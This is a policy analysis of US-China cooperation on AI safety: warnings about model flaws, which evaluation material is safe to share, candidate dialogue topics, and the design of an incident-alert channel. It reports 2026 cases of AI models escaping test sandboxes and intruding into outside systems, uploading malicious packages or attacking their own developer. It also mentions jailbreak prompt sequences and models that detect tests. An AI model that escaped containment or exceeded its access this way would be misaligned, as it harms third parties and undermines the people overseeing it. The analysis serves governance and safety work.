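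OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been sharing information since at least April to detect copying, according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026). This shows that competitors can share security information when they see a common threat. A similar arrangement for safety would have to include the Chinese companies that this one targets.

The dispute makes contact on safety harder. A thorough safety test can require many thousands of questions, and the answers are also useful for training a rival model. An American company that let a Chinese tester question its model would have to limit the number of questions, supervise the test or accept the risk of copying. A Chinese company would hesitate to explain how it trained a model's safeguards if the explanation might be cited in a sanctions case. Contact is easiest on subjects that involve neither model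 outputs nor training data, such as how to isolate an AI agent during a test.

### A dangerous flaw in a Chinese model

If an American company discovers that a short sequence of prompts makes a Chinese open-weight model give detailed help with a biological weapon, telling the developer will mainly improve the next version, because the developer cannot repair copies already in use. The company should also tell cloud companies that host the current version early, because they can filter requests or withdraw the model the same day.

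| Who could receive a warning | What they could do | What the company could send |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud companies hosting the model | Filter requests or withdraw the model | The prompts, without the dangerous answers |
| CAISI | Confirm the flaw and alert other agencies | The full evidence, through a secure channel |
| A Chinese developer outside the Entity List | Correct the next version and warn users | A description and success rates; the prompts after a legal check |
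| Z.ai or another listed developer | The same | Published material; unpublished technical details may need a licence |
| The public | Stop using the model for sensitive work | A summary that does not explain the method |

The company should share the dangerous answers only with the government. Technical information about biological weapons falls under separate export controls, and a developer's own biologists can reproduce the problem from the prompts. The company should also try the prompts on American models before sending them to anyone, because tricks that defeat one model's safeguards often work on others.

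Z.ai is the hardest case. Lawyers could disagree about whether a set of prompts counts as controlled technology, and a company that guesses wrong risks a large fine. Publishing the prompts would remove most of the export problem, but it would also give them to attackers. Export law therefore makes a private warning legally riskier than a public one, even though the private warning is safer for the public. When the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, it issued a temporary licence that expressly allowed people to tell Huawei about security flaws in its products. It could do the same for AI developers without removing any of them from the list.

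Anyone who reports a flaw in a model to a Chinese developer should assume that the Chinese government will see the report. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of software and network equipment to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. That year the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had told an American software foundation about a severe flaw, known as Log4Shell, without promptly telling the ministry. It is unclear whether the rules cover ways around a model's safeguards, but a careful developer would probably report them.

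The developer might also see the warning as a competitor's attempt to damage its reputation, especially if the company giving the warning had accused it of theft. Confirmation from a government tester would help. CAISI and its British counterpart published their findings that Kimi K3 had weak safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Moonshot has since restricted that use, though there is no public evidence that it did so because of the test.

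A Chinese company that found a similar flaw in Claude would also have to explain how it got access to Claude, and its report could become evidence that it had broken Anthropic's rules. American companies could remove this deterrent on their own by promising not to punish anyone who reports a flaw in good faith, as many software companies already promise independent security researchers.

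## What the two sides could share without helping a rival

One message is enough to warn a developer about a flaw in a model, but a government dialogue needs an ongoing subject, and the two governments have not publicly agreed on one. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expects the talks to cover testing models before release and keeping human judgement in command. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that China's public summary of the dialogue listed neither.

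A good first topic would reduce a danger that could spread from one country to the other, without giving the other side much help in building a weapon, catching up in AI or finding weak points to attack. Testing is clearly useful, but it is less clear that sharing tests is safe, because a good test for a dangerous ability contains much of what a developer would need to produce it.

### How a test can teach the ability it measures

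Suppose a company wants to know whether its model can break into computers. Its staff collect a hundred programs with known flaws, tell the model to attack each one, and write software that checks whether the attack worked. They try different instructions and tools to get the model's best performance, since a criminal would do the same. The result is a score, say 30 successes out of 100.

A developer can use nearly all of this to train a model to score higher. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a developer gives a model tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts it to do more of whatever scored well. The hundred programs provide the tasks, and the checking software provides the scores. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that a developer could use a cyber test in this way. The scoring rules alone would help much less, because the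 developer would still have to find the tasks.

The instructions that bring out a model's best performance can be even more sensitive. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. Testers use the phrase to measure what a model can do at its best, and some developers have built it into their products. In biology, the experts' answer key may contain the knowledge that testers hope the model lacks.

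Other safety research has similar side effects. Companies train models on human ratings to make their answers better match what people want. This makes the models safer and also more useful to whoever runs them. Research into what happens inside models has occasionally given engineers ideas for more efficient designs. As RAND points out, efficiency is especially valuable to Chinese developers who cannot buy enough advanced chips.

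Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, distinguish the risk of spreading know-how from the risk of revealing how capable one's own country's AI is. If a delegate says that her country's best model cannot yet stop a certain kind of cyberattack, she teaches nobody how to build a model, but her listeners learn which kind of attack to invest in. Former US officials told Chow they hoped to get this sort of insight from Chinese delegates, so each government will want to hear details that it would not give away itself.

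### What Sheehan's rule leaves out

Sheehan's rule of thumb is that if a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. No one can measure safety that precisely, so the rule amounts to advice to share a technique when it improves safety much more than capability.

The rule does not account for who gets the extra ability. If American companies already use the technique, the whole 2 percent goes to their Chinese competitors. In October Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Taken at face value, those scores imply that a gain of 2 points would have closed about an eighth of the earlier gap but two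 thirds of the later one. Readers who agree with Anthropic's *2028* (2026) that it is "essential" for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments will count the 2 percent as a loss.

On the other hand, a company that is only 3 percent behind would probably have found the technique soon anyway. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers are likely to discover most of what American ones know, but argues that a lead of a few months could still matter, especially if AI progress speeds up.

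The kind of ability matters too. A model that becomes slightly better at translation threatens nobody, while the same improvement in designing viruses might.

Finally, people may use a model more if it is safer. RAND compares this to giving a driver seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage faster driving. Suppose a technique cuts the chance of a serious accident by a quarter at each power station that uses a model. If the operator installs the model in a third more stations, the expected number of accidents is about the same as before (0.75 × 1.33 ≈ 1). If it installs the model in twice as many, the expected number rises by half. The same worry was part of the reason American officials decided not to share permissive action links with Pakistan. These locks prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization, and the officials feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons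 at higher readiness if it had the locks.

Sheehan's rule works best for techniques that do little except make models safer. Guest and Williams suggest some, such as ways to detect when a model is behaving strangely and to stop it from seeking too much influence.

### Where to draw the line

The cautious approach is to avoid technical subjects at first. RAND suggests discussing how companies manage risk, where to set red lines, how to report incidents and how to run a safety institute. The United States could learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it. RAND also argues that contact now makes cooperation possible later. Earlier contact between experts helped the United States share basic information about its nuclear locks with the Soviet Union, while a lack of such contact hindered similar sharing with China and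 Pakistan.

These subjects are safe to discuss partly because they reveal so little. A Chinese official can describe a risk framework fluently without ever having seen a test result, so his American counterpart would learn less about whether China understands the danger, which is what Sheehan hoped talks would reveal.

Singer would therefore have the two sides start by sharing how they test models, including how to organize a red team. He thinks neither side should explain how it tries to get models to disclose sensitive data, and neither should share the specialist knowledge it feeds into models in fields such as biology. He wants the US government to consult the leading AI developers on where the limits lie, while keeping in mind that the companies have their own interests. A company might, for example, call an embarrassing result a trade secret.

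In a paper with Bucknall and other colleagues, Singer is more wary of testing. The researchers compare four areas of cooperation and find that rivals can cooperate more easily on shared protocols and verification methods than on evaluations or shared infrastructure, though they do not advise against the harder areas. Verification is relatively safe because it can be limited to confirming what a country has already declared, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. A dishonest partner might still build a hidden way to cheat into a verification tool, but the two sides could reduce that risk by publishing the code and paying outsiders to look for flaws.

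Bucknall and colleagues make an exception for the software that runs tests. Two countries can use the same software, such as Britain's Inspect, while keeping their own questions and prompts secret. This makes testing easier to discuss than its place in the researchers' ranking suggests.

If even that seems too risky, Sheehan would discuss general approaches to testing instead. According to China Daily, Kyle Chan of Brookings proposes "selective sharing", which would start with limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, before the two sides negotiate what each must disclose. American testers could similarly explain their published results on Kimi K3 to Chinese colleagues and ask what they would have done differently. At the same event, James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was the wrong framework for now because the two countries see the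 risks differently and lack the necessary data. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic.

### Where American and Chinese documents agree

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground in documents that each country had written mainly for its own use. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, scholars' draft laws and company papers. Researchers read them line by line in the original languages and labelled passages by the risk or kind of governance they concerned. They extracted 430 quotations, 241 from Chinese documents and 189 from American ones. Two researchers independently graded the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and discussed disagreements until they agreed. They did not use a formal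 statistical measure of how consistent the labelling was.

They found strong overlap on making AI reliable, telling users how it works, using AI to improve safety, and consulting a range of interested groups. It was moderate on dangerous abilities, cybersecurity, model evaluation, and red-teaming, and weak on privacy and legal liability. The two countries therefore agreed more about ordinary product quality than about the dangers their governments now want to discuss.

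Biological and chemical weapons are an example of moderate overlap. A Chinese standards committee mentioned these weapons in a 2024 document on AI safety but removed the reference from a later draft. CAICT included hazardous chemicals among the more than 20 subjects in its tests, but classed them as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. American officials were asking whether AI made a weapon easier to build than an internet search alone did. A model that refused to name a poison could pass the Chinese test but fail the American one if it helped someone fix a failed laboratory procedure.

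The study reflects the situation in 2024, which has since changed. Government agencies supplied 161 of the 189 American quotations, many of them from a Biden executive order that Trump has since revoked. CAICT has added deception and loss of control to its benchmark, so the overlap on dangerous abilities is probably greater today. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that the subjects the two countries agree on are not necessarily the most valuable to discuss. They recommend leaving product reliability to technical standards talks and having the governments discuss tests for dangerous abilities and ways to keep advanced models from non-state actors.

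### What former negotiators expect

Kimmel polled former US officials and Track 2 participants, who rated each of the twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value. Feasibility meant the chance that a government dialogue would make meaningful progress on the topic, and value meant how much the topic could help reduce serious risks from advanced AI.

Kimmel found that both groups broadly considered cooperation on the topics valuable, though the Track 2 group thought them more urgent. The former officials were more pessimistic about feasibility. When Kimmel combined value and feasibility, the leading topics were AI-enabled CBRN threats, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and renewed talks on nuclear risk. Software repair was not among them, although it and nuclear risk were the only topics on which the former officials had thought progress more likely than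 not.

The two groups' different experiences probably explain much of the split. The former officials had watched governments fail to agree, while people in Track 2 meetings talk to Chinese experts who chose to come, without either side having to sign anything.

The order of the topics deserves little weight. There were only seven former officials, so if one changed a topic's score from 2 to 4, its average would rise by almost 0.3 points, which could easily reorder topics with similar scores. A different former diplomat, with different contacts, might have assembled a more hopeful or gloomier group. The officials were all American, so their ratings are weak evidence of what Beijing would consider feasible. Kimmel also took some of his topics from Siddiqui and colleagues, so it is not surprising that the two studies identified similar ones.

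### Six possible first topics

The table applies the limits discussed above to the leading candidates.

| Topic | What the two sides could exchange | What each should withhold |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN misuse | Rules for deciding when a model is too risky to release; ways to restrict access to its biology functions | Test questions, experts' answers and details of what a model gets right |
| Misuse by non-state actors | Common patterns of misuse; ways to check customers and protect weights | Users' identities, intelligence sources and the layout of security systems |
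| Nuclear command | What counts as human control; how to train officers to question a machine's advice | How warning and command systems work and where they might fail |
| Evaluation methods | How to organize red teams; checks on whether a test is reliable; software for running tests | Dangerous tasks; prompts that bring out a model's best performance |
| Repair of open-source software | Finished repairs, sent to the people who maintain the software | Working attacks; flaws that nobody has repaired yet |
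| Loss of control | Designs for closed test environments; signs that a model has noticed a test | Weaknesses in environments now in use; training methods |

The two governments' shared interest is clearest on CBRN misuse, because neither wants a terrorist group to have a new pathogen and an epidemic would cross borders. The details of CBRN misuse are also the most dangerous to share, so the exchange should stay at the level of policy. Officials in both countries may object even to policy discussions, because each government has publicly questioned whether the other complies with the treaty banning biological weapons, and delegates could suspect that their counterparts also advise a weapons programme.

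In May, Bessent wanted to discuss misuse of AI by non-state actors, but the two sides would have difficulty agreeing on who those actors are. A US official could describe how criminals disguise their requests to a model, but would refuse to pass on information about a user whom Beijing might consider a political enemy. Open-weight models are another obstacle, because criminals can get a dangerous model most easily if its weights are published. MacCarthy and Schonander oppose using the talks to press China to restrict open models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold its industry back. They would have the two sides discuss how to make open models more secure, which is an unsolved technical problem.

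For talks on nuclear command, officials already have a sentence to work from in the Lima statement. The armed forces are the most likely to object. China has the smaller arsenal and depends more on secrecy to protect it, so its officers have good reason not to describe how their systems work. Talks about training and the meaning of human control would reveal less, but they would do little about frontier models in civilian companies.

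Evaluation methods are on the American agenda, but RAND's approach would leave out most of the technical content, and some Chinese experts fear that joint testing would become a way to spy on their companies. The two sides could begin with ways to make tests more reliable, such as methods for detecting whether a model has already seen the questions. Testers in both countries need these methods, and sharing them would not teach anyone how to build a weapon. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early versions of secure environments in which testers can evaluate a model without revealing the test data.

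Repairing open-source software would protect both countries, since their companies use much of the same code. After Mythos appeared, the US Treasury worked with the 11 largest American banks to repair flaws, Bessent said in The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which lets selected organizations use Mythos to find and fix weaknesses, had grown to 150 organizations in 15 countries by July. None was Chinese, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. They think such access is too politically sensitive to put on the agenda.

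Companies can share repairs for software flaws without sharing the AI model that found them. But attackers can use a flaw that hasn't been repaired, and they can learn from even a finished repair where the weakness was, so everybody has to install it quickly once it is released. Intelligence agencies may also object, because they sometimes keep flaws secret for their own use. As a modest first step, the two sides could agree that their companies will send repairs directly to the software's maintainers and warn major users at the same time.

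Loss of control is probably the best technical topic to start with. Neither government gains from a rival's model that nobody can control, and knowing how to contain a model does little to improve anyone's weapons. Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern about loss of control in China in 2024, but far more discussion of it in the United States. Chinese interest has grown since then, as the *Qiushi* essay and the tests by Shanghai AI Lab show. Guest and Williams had already listed tests for abilities that would help a model evade oversight among the few kinds of evaluation whose technical details experts could share. At the Brookings event in October, Sheehan proposed exchanges on such tests, on models that behave differently when they detect a test, and on building closed environments that a model can't escape.

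Sharing still carries risks. An army might trust a well-contained AI agent with more dangerous jobs, which is RAND's point about seatbelts and brakes. Detailed descriptions of the tests could also end up in training data, and new models might then learn to recognize the tests. The experts would have to exchange those details privately, but they could publish the designs of the closed environments, which other developers also need.

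## How a warning line for AI incidents would work

When a model escapes a closed test environment and breaks into someone else's computers, usually only its developer can say with confidence that nobody ordered the intrusion. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September would let one government pass that information to the other before officials there reach their own conclusion.

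### One sentence of official text

China's official terms for the channel are a single sentence in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which records an agreement to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American version, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), adds no further terms.

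Most of the information since then has come from Bessent. On 10 November he described a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, within a dialogue meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reports. Chinese officials have been less specific. Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry said on 28 September that China was willing to keep talking through the AI dialogue "and other channels", according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), but he gave no terms for an alert channel.

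The two governments have not defined "incident" or said who would staff the channel, how quickly an alert must go out or what the receiver should do with it. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that such gaps could lead to the misreading the channel is meant to prevent, according to EconoTimes.

In Bessent's version, each government would report incidents involving its own models. This works for a closed model on its developer's servers, but works badly when a criminal group in a third country has downloaded and altered a Chinese open-weight model, because the Chinese government may not know about the incident. Under a better rule, the government with authority over the people running the model would report the incident, and the developer's government would be asked to help if it could.

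A second line complicates the staffing question. The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the two agreements together. If an American AI agent were found in the control system of a Chinese port, Chinese officials could reasonably use either line, and the Americans on one might not know what their colleagues on the other had said. The tariff negotiators who have handled AI this year also do not staff a desk overnight.

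### Trying a threshold on the accidents of 2026

Several AI models entered real outside systems during tests in 2026, so officials can try out a threshold on actual cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four of them. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, August 2026) and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September 2026) each report a similar case. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and in June one of them entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

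A sensible threshold would require an urgent alert if a model has entered a computer system in the other country without permission, has put harmful code where people in that country are likely to pick it up, or is still running somewhere its developer cannot reach. Other serious accidents could go into a monthly summary.

| What happened | Urgent alert? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | Yes | Chinese companies publish models there, and tampering could have spread to their users |
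| An Anthropic model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository | Yes | People in any country could have installed it |
| An Anthropic model in a British government test sent malicious code to a real software project | Probably | The project's users could be anywhere |
| Google's and Meta's models entered other companies' systems | Only if a company or its computers were in China | Otherwise China has nothing to defend |
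| An OpenAI model entered the Australian statistics service | No | Australia needs the warning |
| MiniMax's M4 escaped from a test and attacked the company's own systems | No | It stayed inside the company |

The British case shows that the details can be awkward. The UK AI Security Institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. But a British agency was running an American model, so under Bessent's version the United States would have had to warn China about a test that the US itself may have learned about from Britain.

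All the outside intrusions in the table involved American models. This may partly reflect how much companies disclose, since the Chinese companies publish far less about safety. If the pattern continues, Americans will make most of the reports at first, which some in Washington will dislike.

The deadline for reporting an accident should run from the moment the developer discovers it, because a company cannot report an accident it has not noticed. A deadline that ran from the moment a model escaped could pass before the developer knew. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *США и Китай создадут канал связи по инцидентам с ИИ* (2026) reports that American models attacked digital infrastructure in the United States and Mexico, and that their developers were slow to find out. The newspaper belongs to the Russian government and does not say how slow they were, so this is weak evidence about the length of the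 delay.

The developer then has to tell its own government. A 2025 California law gave frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it put somebody in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Those reports go to US authorities, and nobody is required to tell China. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents set much shorter deadlines, including one hour for operators of critical infrastructure. But they mainly require the victim of an intrusion to report it, and may not cover an AI company whose model broke into someone else's system. If Washington promised to alert Beijing within six hours, it would first have to require OpenAI to report an incident within perhaps three hours.

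The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* describes expert proposals for an autonomous AI hotline, human control over consequential cyberattacks, and a red line around nuclear systems. In the worst cases, where officials might have only minutes, a warning would probably arrive too late, and the rules that keep humans in control would matter more. The warning line would be most useful in the hours and days after an intrusion, while a government decides whom to blame.

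### What a warning is worth

Suppose Chinese investigators trace an intrusion to an American AI laboratory. Before hearing anything from Washington, they think it 80 percent likely that somebody ordered it. Suppose also that the United States sends a warning after 60 percent of accidents, and that it sends a false one after 10 percent of deliberate attacks. These numbers are purely an illustration. For 100 such intrusions they give the following:

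| | Warning | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Accidental | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Of the 20 intrusions with a warning, 8 are deliberate, so a warning lowers the investigators' estimate that an intrusion is deliberate from 80 percent to 40. Of the 80 without a warning, 72 are deliberate, so the lack of one raises the estimate to 90 percent. The average estimate is still 80 percent (0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 90). A warning line therefore leaves officials equally suspicious overall, but makes them less suspicious in the cases where they are most likely to be wrong and more suspicious in the rest.

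If attackers send warnings as often as the innocent do, after 60 percent of intrusions, then warnings follow 48 of the 80 attacks and 12 of the 20 accidents. Attacks make up 80 percent of the intrusions with warnings (48 of 60), the same share as among all intrusions, so a warning doesn't help investigators tell an attack from an accident.

In this example, making warnings harder to fake helps more than issuing them more diligently. If the United States became more diligent and warned after 90 percent of accidents, a warning would lower the estimate to about 31 percent. If warnings instead became harder to fake, so that only 2 percent of attacks came with one, a warning would lower the estimate to about 12 percent.

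Greater diligence would also mean that silence raised the estimate to 97 percent, so a company that had honestly failed to notice its own accident would look almost certainly guilty. This is a problem for one Chinese idea in the list that Yuyuan Tantian published, which is to impose consequences on a side that fails to report. Any penalty should depend on evidence that the government knew about the incident and kept quiet.

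### What an alert should contain

An alert is hard to fake if sending it would ruin an attack. The sender could list every password the model took and every system it entered, including any the victim doesn't yet know were breached. The sender could also say when the developer will shut the model down, which the victim can check against its own network traffic. Sharing these details would end a spy agency's access but do almost no harm to an innocent company.

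An alert is also much more convincing if it arrives before the victim complains. Hackers working for a government usually want to be able to deny it, and sending an early warning gives up that deniability. Once the victim has traced the intrusion, a guilty government has every reason to call it an accident, just as an innocent one would, so the message is weaker evidence of innocence.

None of this is foolproof. A patient attacker could reveal ten compromised machines to keep an eleventh hidden. An intelligence agency might run an operation from an AI company's servers so that it could call the operation an accident if caught. Officials should therefore be less willing to believe a laboratory's third claim of an accident than its first.

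The sender can leave out the model's instructions, its training and the weakness in the test environment, which would help a rival more than the victim. Whether to share the software flaw the model used to get in is a harder decision, because the victim needs to know about it to fix it, but the same flaw may exist on thousands of American computers. The sender could tell the software's maintainer at the same time, so that work on a fix begins before many people know about the flaw.

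The receiver should have limited obligations in return. It could acknowledge the alert within an hour, name an engineer who can answer questions, and say whether the intrusion has stopped on its side. A promise not to retaliate would go too far, because at 40 percent the intrusion may well still be an attack, and the promise would give attackers a reason to send false warnings. The receiver could more easily keep a promise to wait a day before making a public accusation, unless the damage was continuing.

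The United States and the Soviet Union divided the duties in roughly this way in a 1971 agreement, which put nearly all of them on the country whose weapon was involved. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorized incident that might set off one of its own nuclear weapons, and to do everything it could to make the weapon harmless. Either could also ask for information about an unexplained incident.

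### The Moscow hotline

Berkowitz writes that some people have likened the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone", the line that Washington and Moscow opened in August 1963. That line connected a pair of teletype terminals, not telephones, by a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language, and the other side translated. The designers preferred text because leaders could think before replying and an interpreter's mistake was less likely to start a crisis. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters had taken roughly twelve hours to reach the White House in readable form.

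Military communications staff and translators watched the American terminal day and night. Operators at the two ends exchanged test messages every hour, using harmless passages from writers such as Shakespeare and Chekhov. Because of these tests, both sides knew the line worked when their leaders first needed it in a crisis, during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967.

One exchange in that war closely resembles an AI incident alert. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Soviet commanders might have thought the Americans were joining the war. President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow over the hotline where the aircraft were going and why, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that he had passed the message to Egypt. Soviet forces could see the aircraft for themselves, so Johnson's message was easy to check.

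### The call Beijing did not take

The American and Chinese defence ministries agreed to set up a Defense Telephone Link in 2008. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart. Kimmel writes that the People's Liberation Army did not connect the call, and fears that a hotline for AI could go unused in the same way. China's defence ministry said a few days later that it had refused the call because the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation, so the equipment had apparently worked.

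In an earlier case at a higher level, President Jiang Zemin declined to speak to President Bill Clinton for several days after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The two countries had opened a line between their leaders the year before.

Several things may explain this practice. A Chinese officer who answers a call in a crisis risks saying something the Party leadership has not approved, so it is safer not to answer until the leaders settle on a position. Refusing a call also shows anger, and taking it immediately might look like accepting the American version of events. Some Chinese strategists add that good crisis lines would make American forces bolder near China's coast, because the Americans would expect to settle any collision by phone. Guo's statement of 28 September would allow the same kind of protest over AI. He called AI exchanges integral to a relationship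 based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", so a government that believed Washington had broken those terms could suspend the exchanges.

But Beijing has been more willing to give notice of missile launches. Since 2009, China and Russia have had an agreement to notify each other of them, and in September 2024 China gave the United States some advance notice before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. These launches are only a partial precedent, because Chinese officials planned and controlled them and had nothing to apologize for. Still, they suggest that Beijing is more comfortable with a standard notice than with an unscheduled conversation between ministers.

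### Making it easier to answer

The simplest lesson from the 1963 hotline is to send alerts as text. A written alert arrives whether or not a minister wants to talk, and the receiver can act on it without appearing to forgive the other country. Austin's call needed someone to answer it, but an engineer sending a list of compromised machines needs only a working address and, ideally, confirmation that the list arrived.

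Technical staff at both ends would help for a similar reason. An engineer can say which servers a model reached without taking a position on whose fault it was. But a Chinese engineer would still need permission to answer. The two governments could approve a form in advance and authorize the duty staff to send it, acknowledge it and answer a fixed set of follow-up questions. Beijing would then make the political decision once, when relations were calm, and would have to issue a new order to stop the messages.

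Routine tests would show that the line works and is staffed at both ends. The staff could also rehearse with real cases, in the spirit of the "selective sharing" that Kyle Chan proposed in China Daily. The Hugging Face break-in would make a good exercise because it is already partly public. The American team would write the alert it wishes it could have sent, and the Chinese team would say what else it would have needed to know.

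Regular low-level use matters most, because if the line carried only news of disasters, every message would look like a sign of one. Kelly and colleagues call for a "habit of talking" before the first AI crisis, and the monthly summaries would help form it with little effort. Since 1988, American and Russian staff have exchanged routine notices about missiles and inspections through round-the-clock centres. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it said it would still give notice of ballistic missile launches. Those notices had been routine for 35 years by then, and Washington and Beijing will have much less time to form such a habit before they need their line.

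The two governments could start the tests before settling the harder questions about thresholds and deadlines. Beijing is more likely to agree to a daily test message now, while relations are unusually good, than in the weeks after another incident like the spy balloon. Bessent said in November that the two presidents had never met so often in a single year and that he expected them to meet again in Miami, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

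## Who could speak for each government

Deciding what the warning line covers and what companies must report takes much more authority than exchanging test messages, and it also takes some understanding of how frontier models fail. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis from mid-2026, argues that neither government has combined this authority with technical understanding, a problem it calls the "expertise-authority gap". The people who test models have little say over what companies release, while most of the officials with power cannot judge a model for themselves.

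To negotiate about frontier models, a government would have to test them, assess the risks to national security, predict the effects on its industry, conduct the diplomacy and get decisions from its leader. Asia Society finds that all five functions exist in Washington and Beijing, but no agency in either capital combines them. When presidents endorse talks under these conditions, they get "a channel rather than a process", meaning that officials can meet but nobody is responsible for the work between meetings.

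### Who went to Geneva in 2024

At the Geneva talks of May 2024, Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology and national security on Biden's National Security Council, led the American team with Seth Center, then the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. China gave the lead to the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania rather than to the ministry's arms control department.

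According to Singer, the Americans wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, and the Chinese wanted relief from export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander say the talks were about military uses of AI and "veered into political and trade concerns" because the delegations did not match.

Sources disagree about whom the United States sent. Singer, like MacCarthy and Schonander, writes that Washington sent technical experts. Asia Society writes that generalists staffed the talks and that both sides lacked technical capacity. Both could be partly right, since Chhabra and Center were policy officials (Center trained as a historian) but may have brought specialists. If Singer is right, the meeting achieved little even though the American team had the necessary knowledge. Nearly all the complaints about the Chinese delegation come from Americans, and China has not publicly explained whom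 it sent.

Neither the Geneva channel nor Center's post at the State Department survived the change of administration. Asia Society blames this mainly on staffing, because no institution that both understood frontier models and had power over them had a stake in continuing. A simpler explanation is that Trump's officials were not interested. The US AI Safety Institute did survive, renamed CAISI and with a different mission, so a link between testing agencies might have lasted longer than one between political appointees.

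### Poor staffing or plain mistrust

Mistrust could also explain much of this record. A government that mainly wants restrictions lifted has good reason to send diplomats, so China's aims may have determined who it sent, and the make-up of its delegation may have had little effect of its own. Geopolitechs also reports Chinese worries that better staffing would not remove, including that checking a frontier model properly could require access to its training data, weights and code. An engineer would understand that problem better than a diplomat and might be more alarmed by it.

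The results of other meetings fit Asia Society's argument fairly well. In Lima, two presidents with full authority and no need for technical detail agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons. The scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, who had the knowledge but no authority, wrote detailed, nonbinding red lines. In September 2026, Bessent and He Lifeng, both close to their presidents, helped produce an agreement on a warning line that does not define "incident".

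The scientists in the 1990s programme between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories had both expertise and official approval, but a political dispute still ended it. The gap between expertise and official approval therefore explains why leaders' agreements have produced so little working detail, but it does not show that better delegations could withstand a political crisis. Asia Society attributes only the lack of detail to this gap, and accepts that mistrust and competition "remain fundamental".

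### Washington's many owners

Bessent leads for the United States because the AI dialogue grew out of trade negotiations that Trump had already assigned to him. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he set out the American position before the New York session, saying Washington was open to discussing risks the two countries share. He set out the position again in November, before the Shenzhen summit. Trump trusts him, but the Treasury has little experience with AI policy, and his small staff must coordinate many agencies that each want to take part.

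On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that partly settled who tests models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to design classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any licensing requirement.

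Asia Society describes the tests as the work of security agencies in coordination with CAISI, but the order never mentions CAISI. It tells the agencies designing the tests to consult the Commerce Department through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent. It does not require the NSA director to consult Commerce before designating a model. The order does not name the State Department or the Energy Department.

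An American negotiator could therefore explain the procedure to a Chinese counterpart, but not the threshold, which is secret. She could not promise that a company would submit a model for testing or delay its release. The testing covers only cyber abilities, so the order gives her nothing to offer on biological weapons or loss of control.

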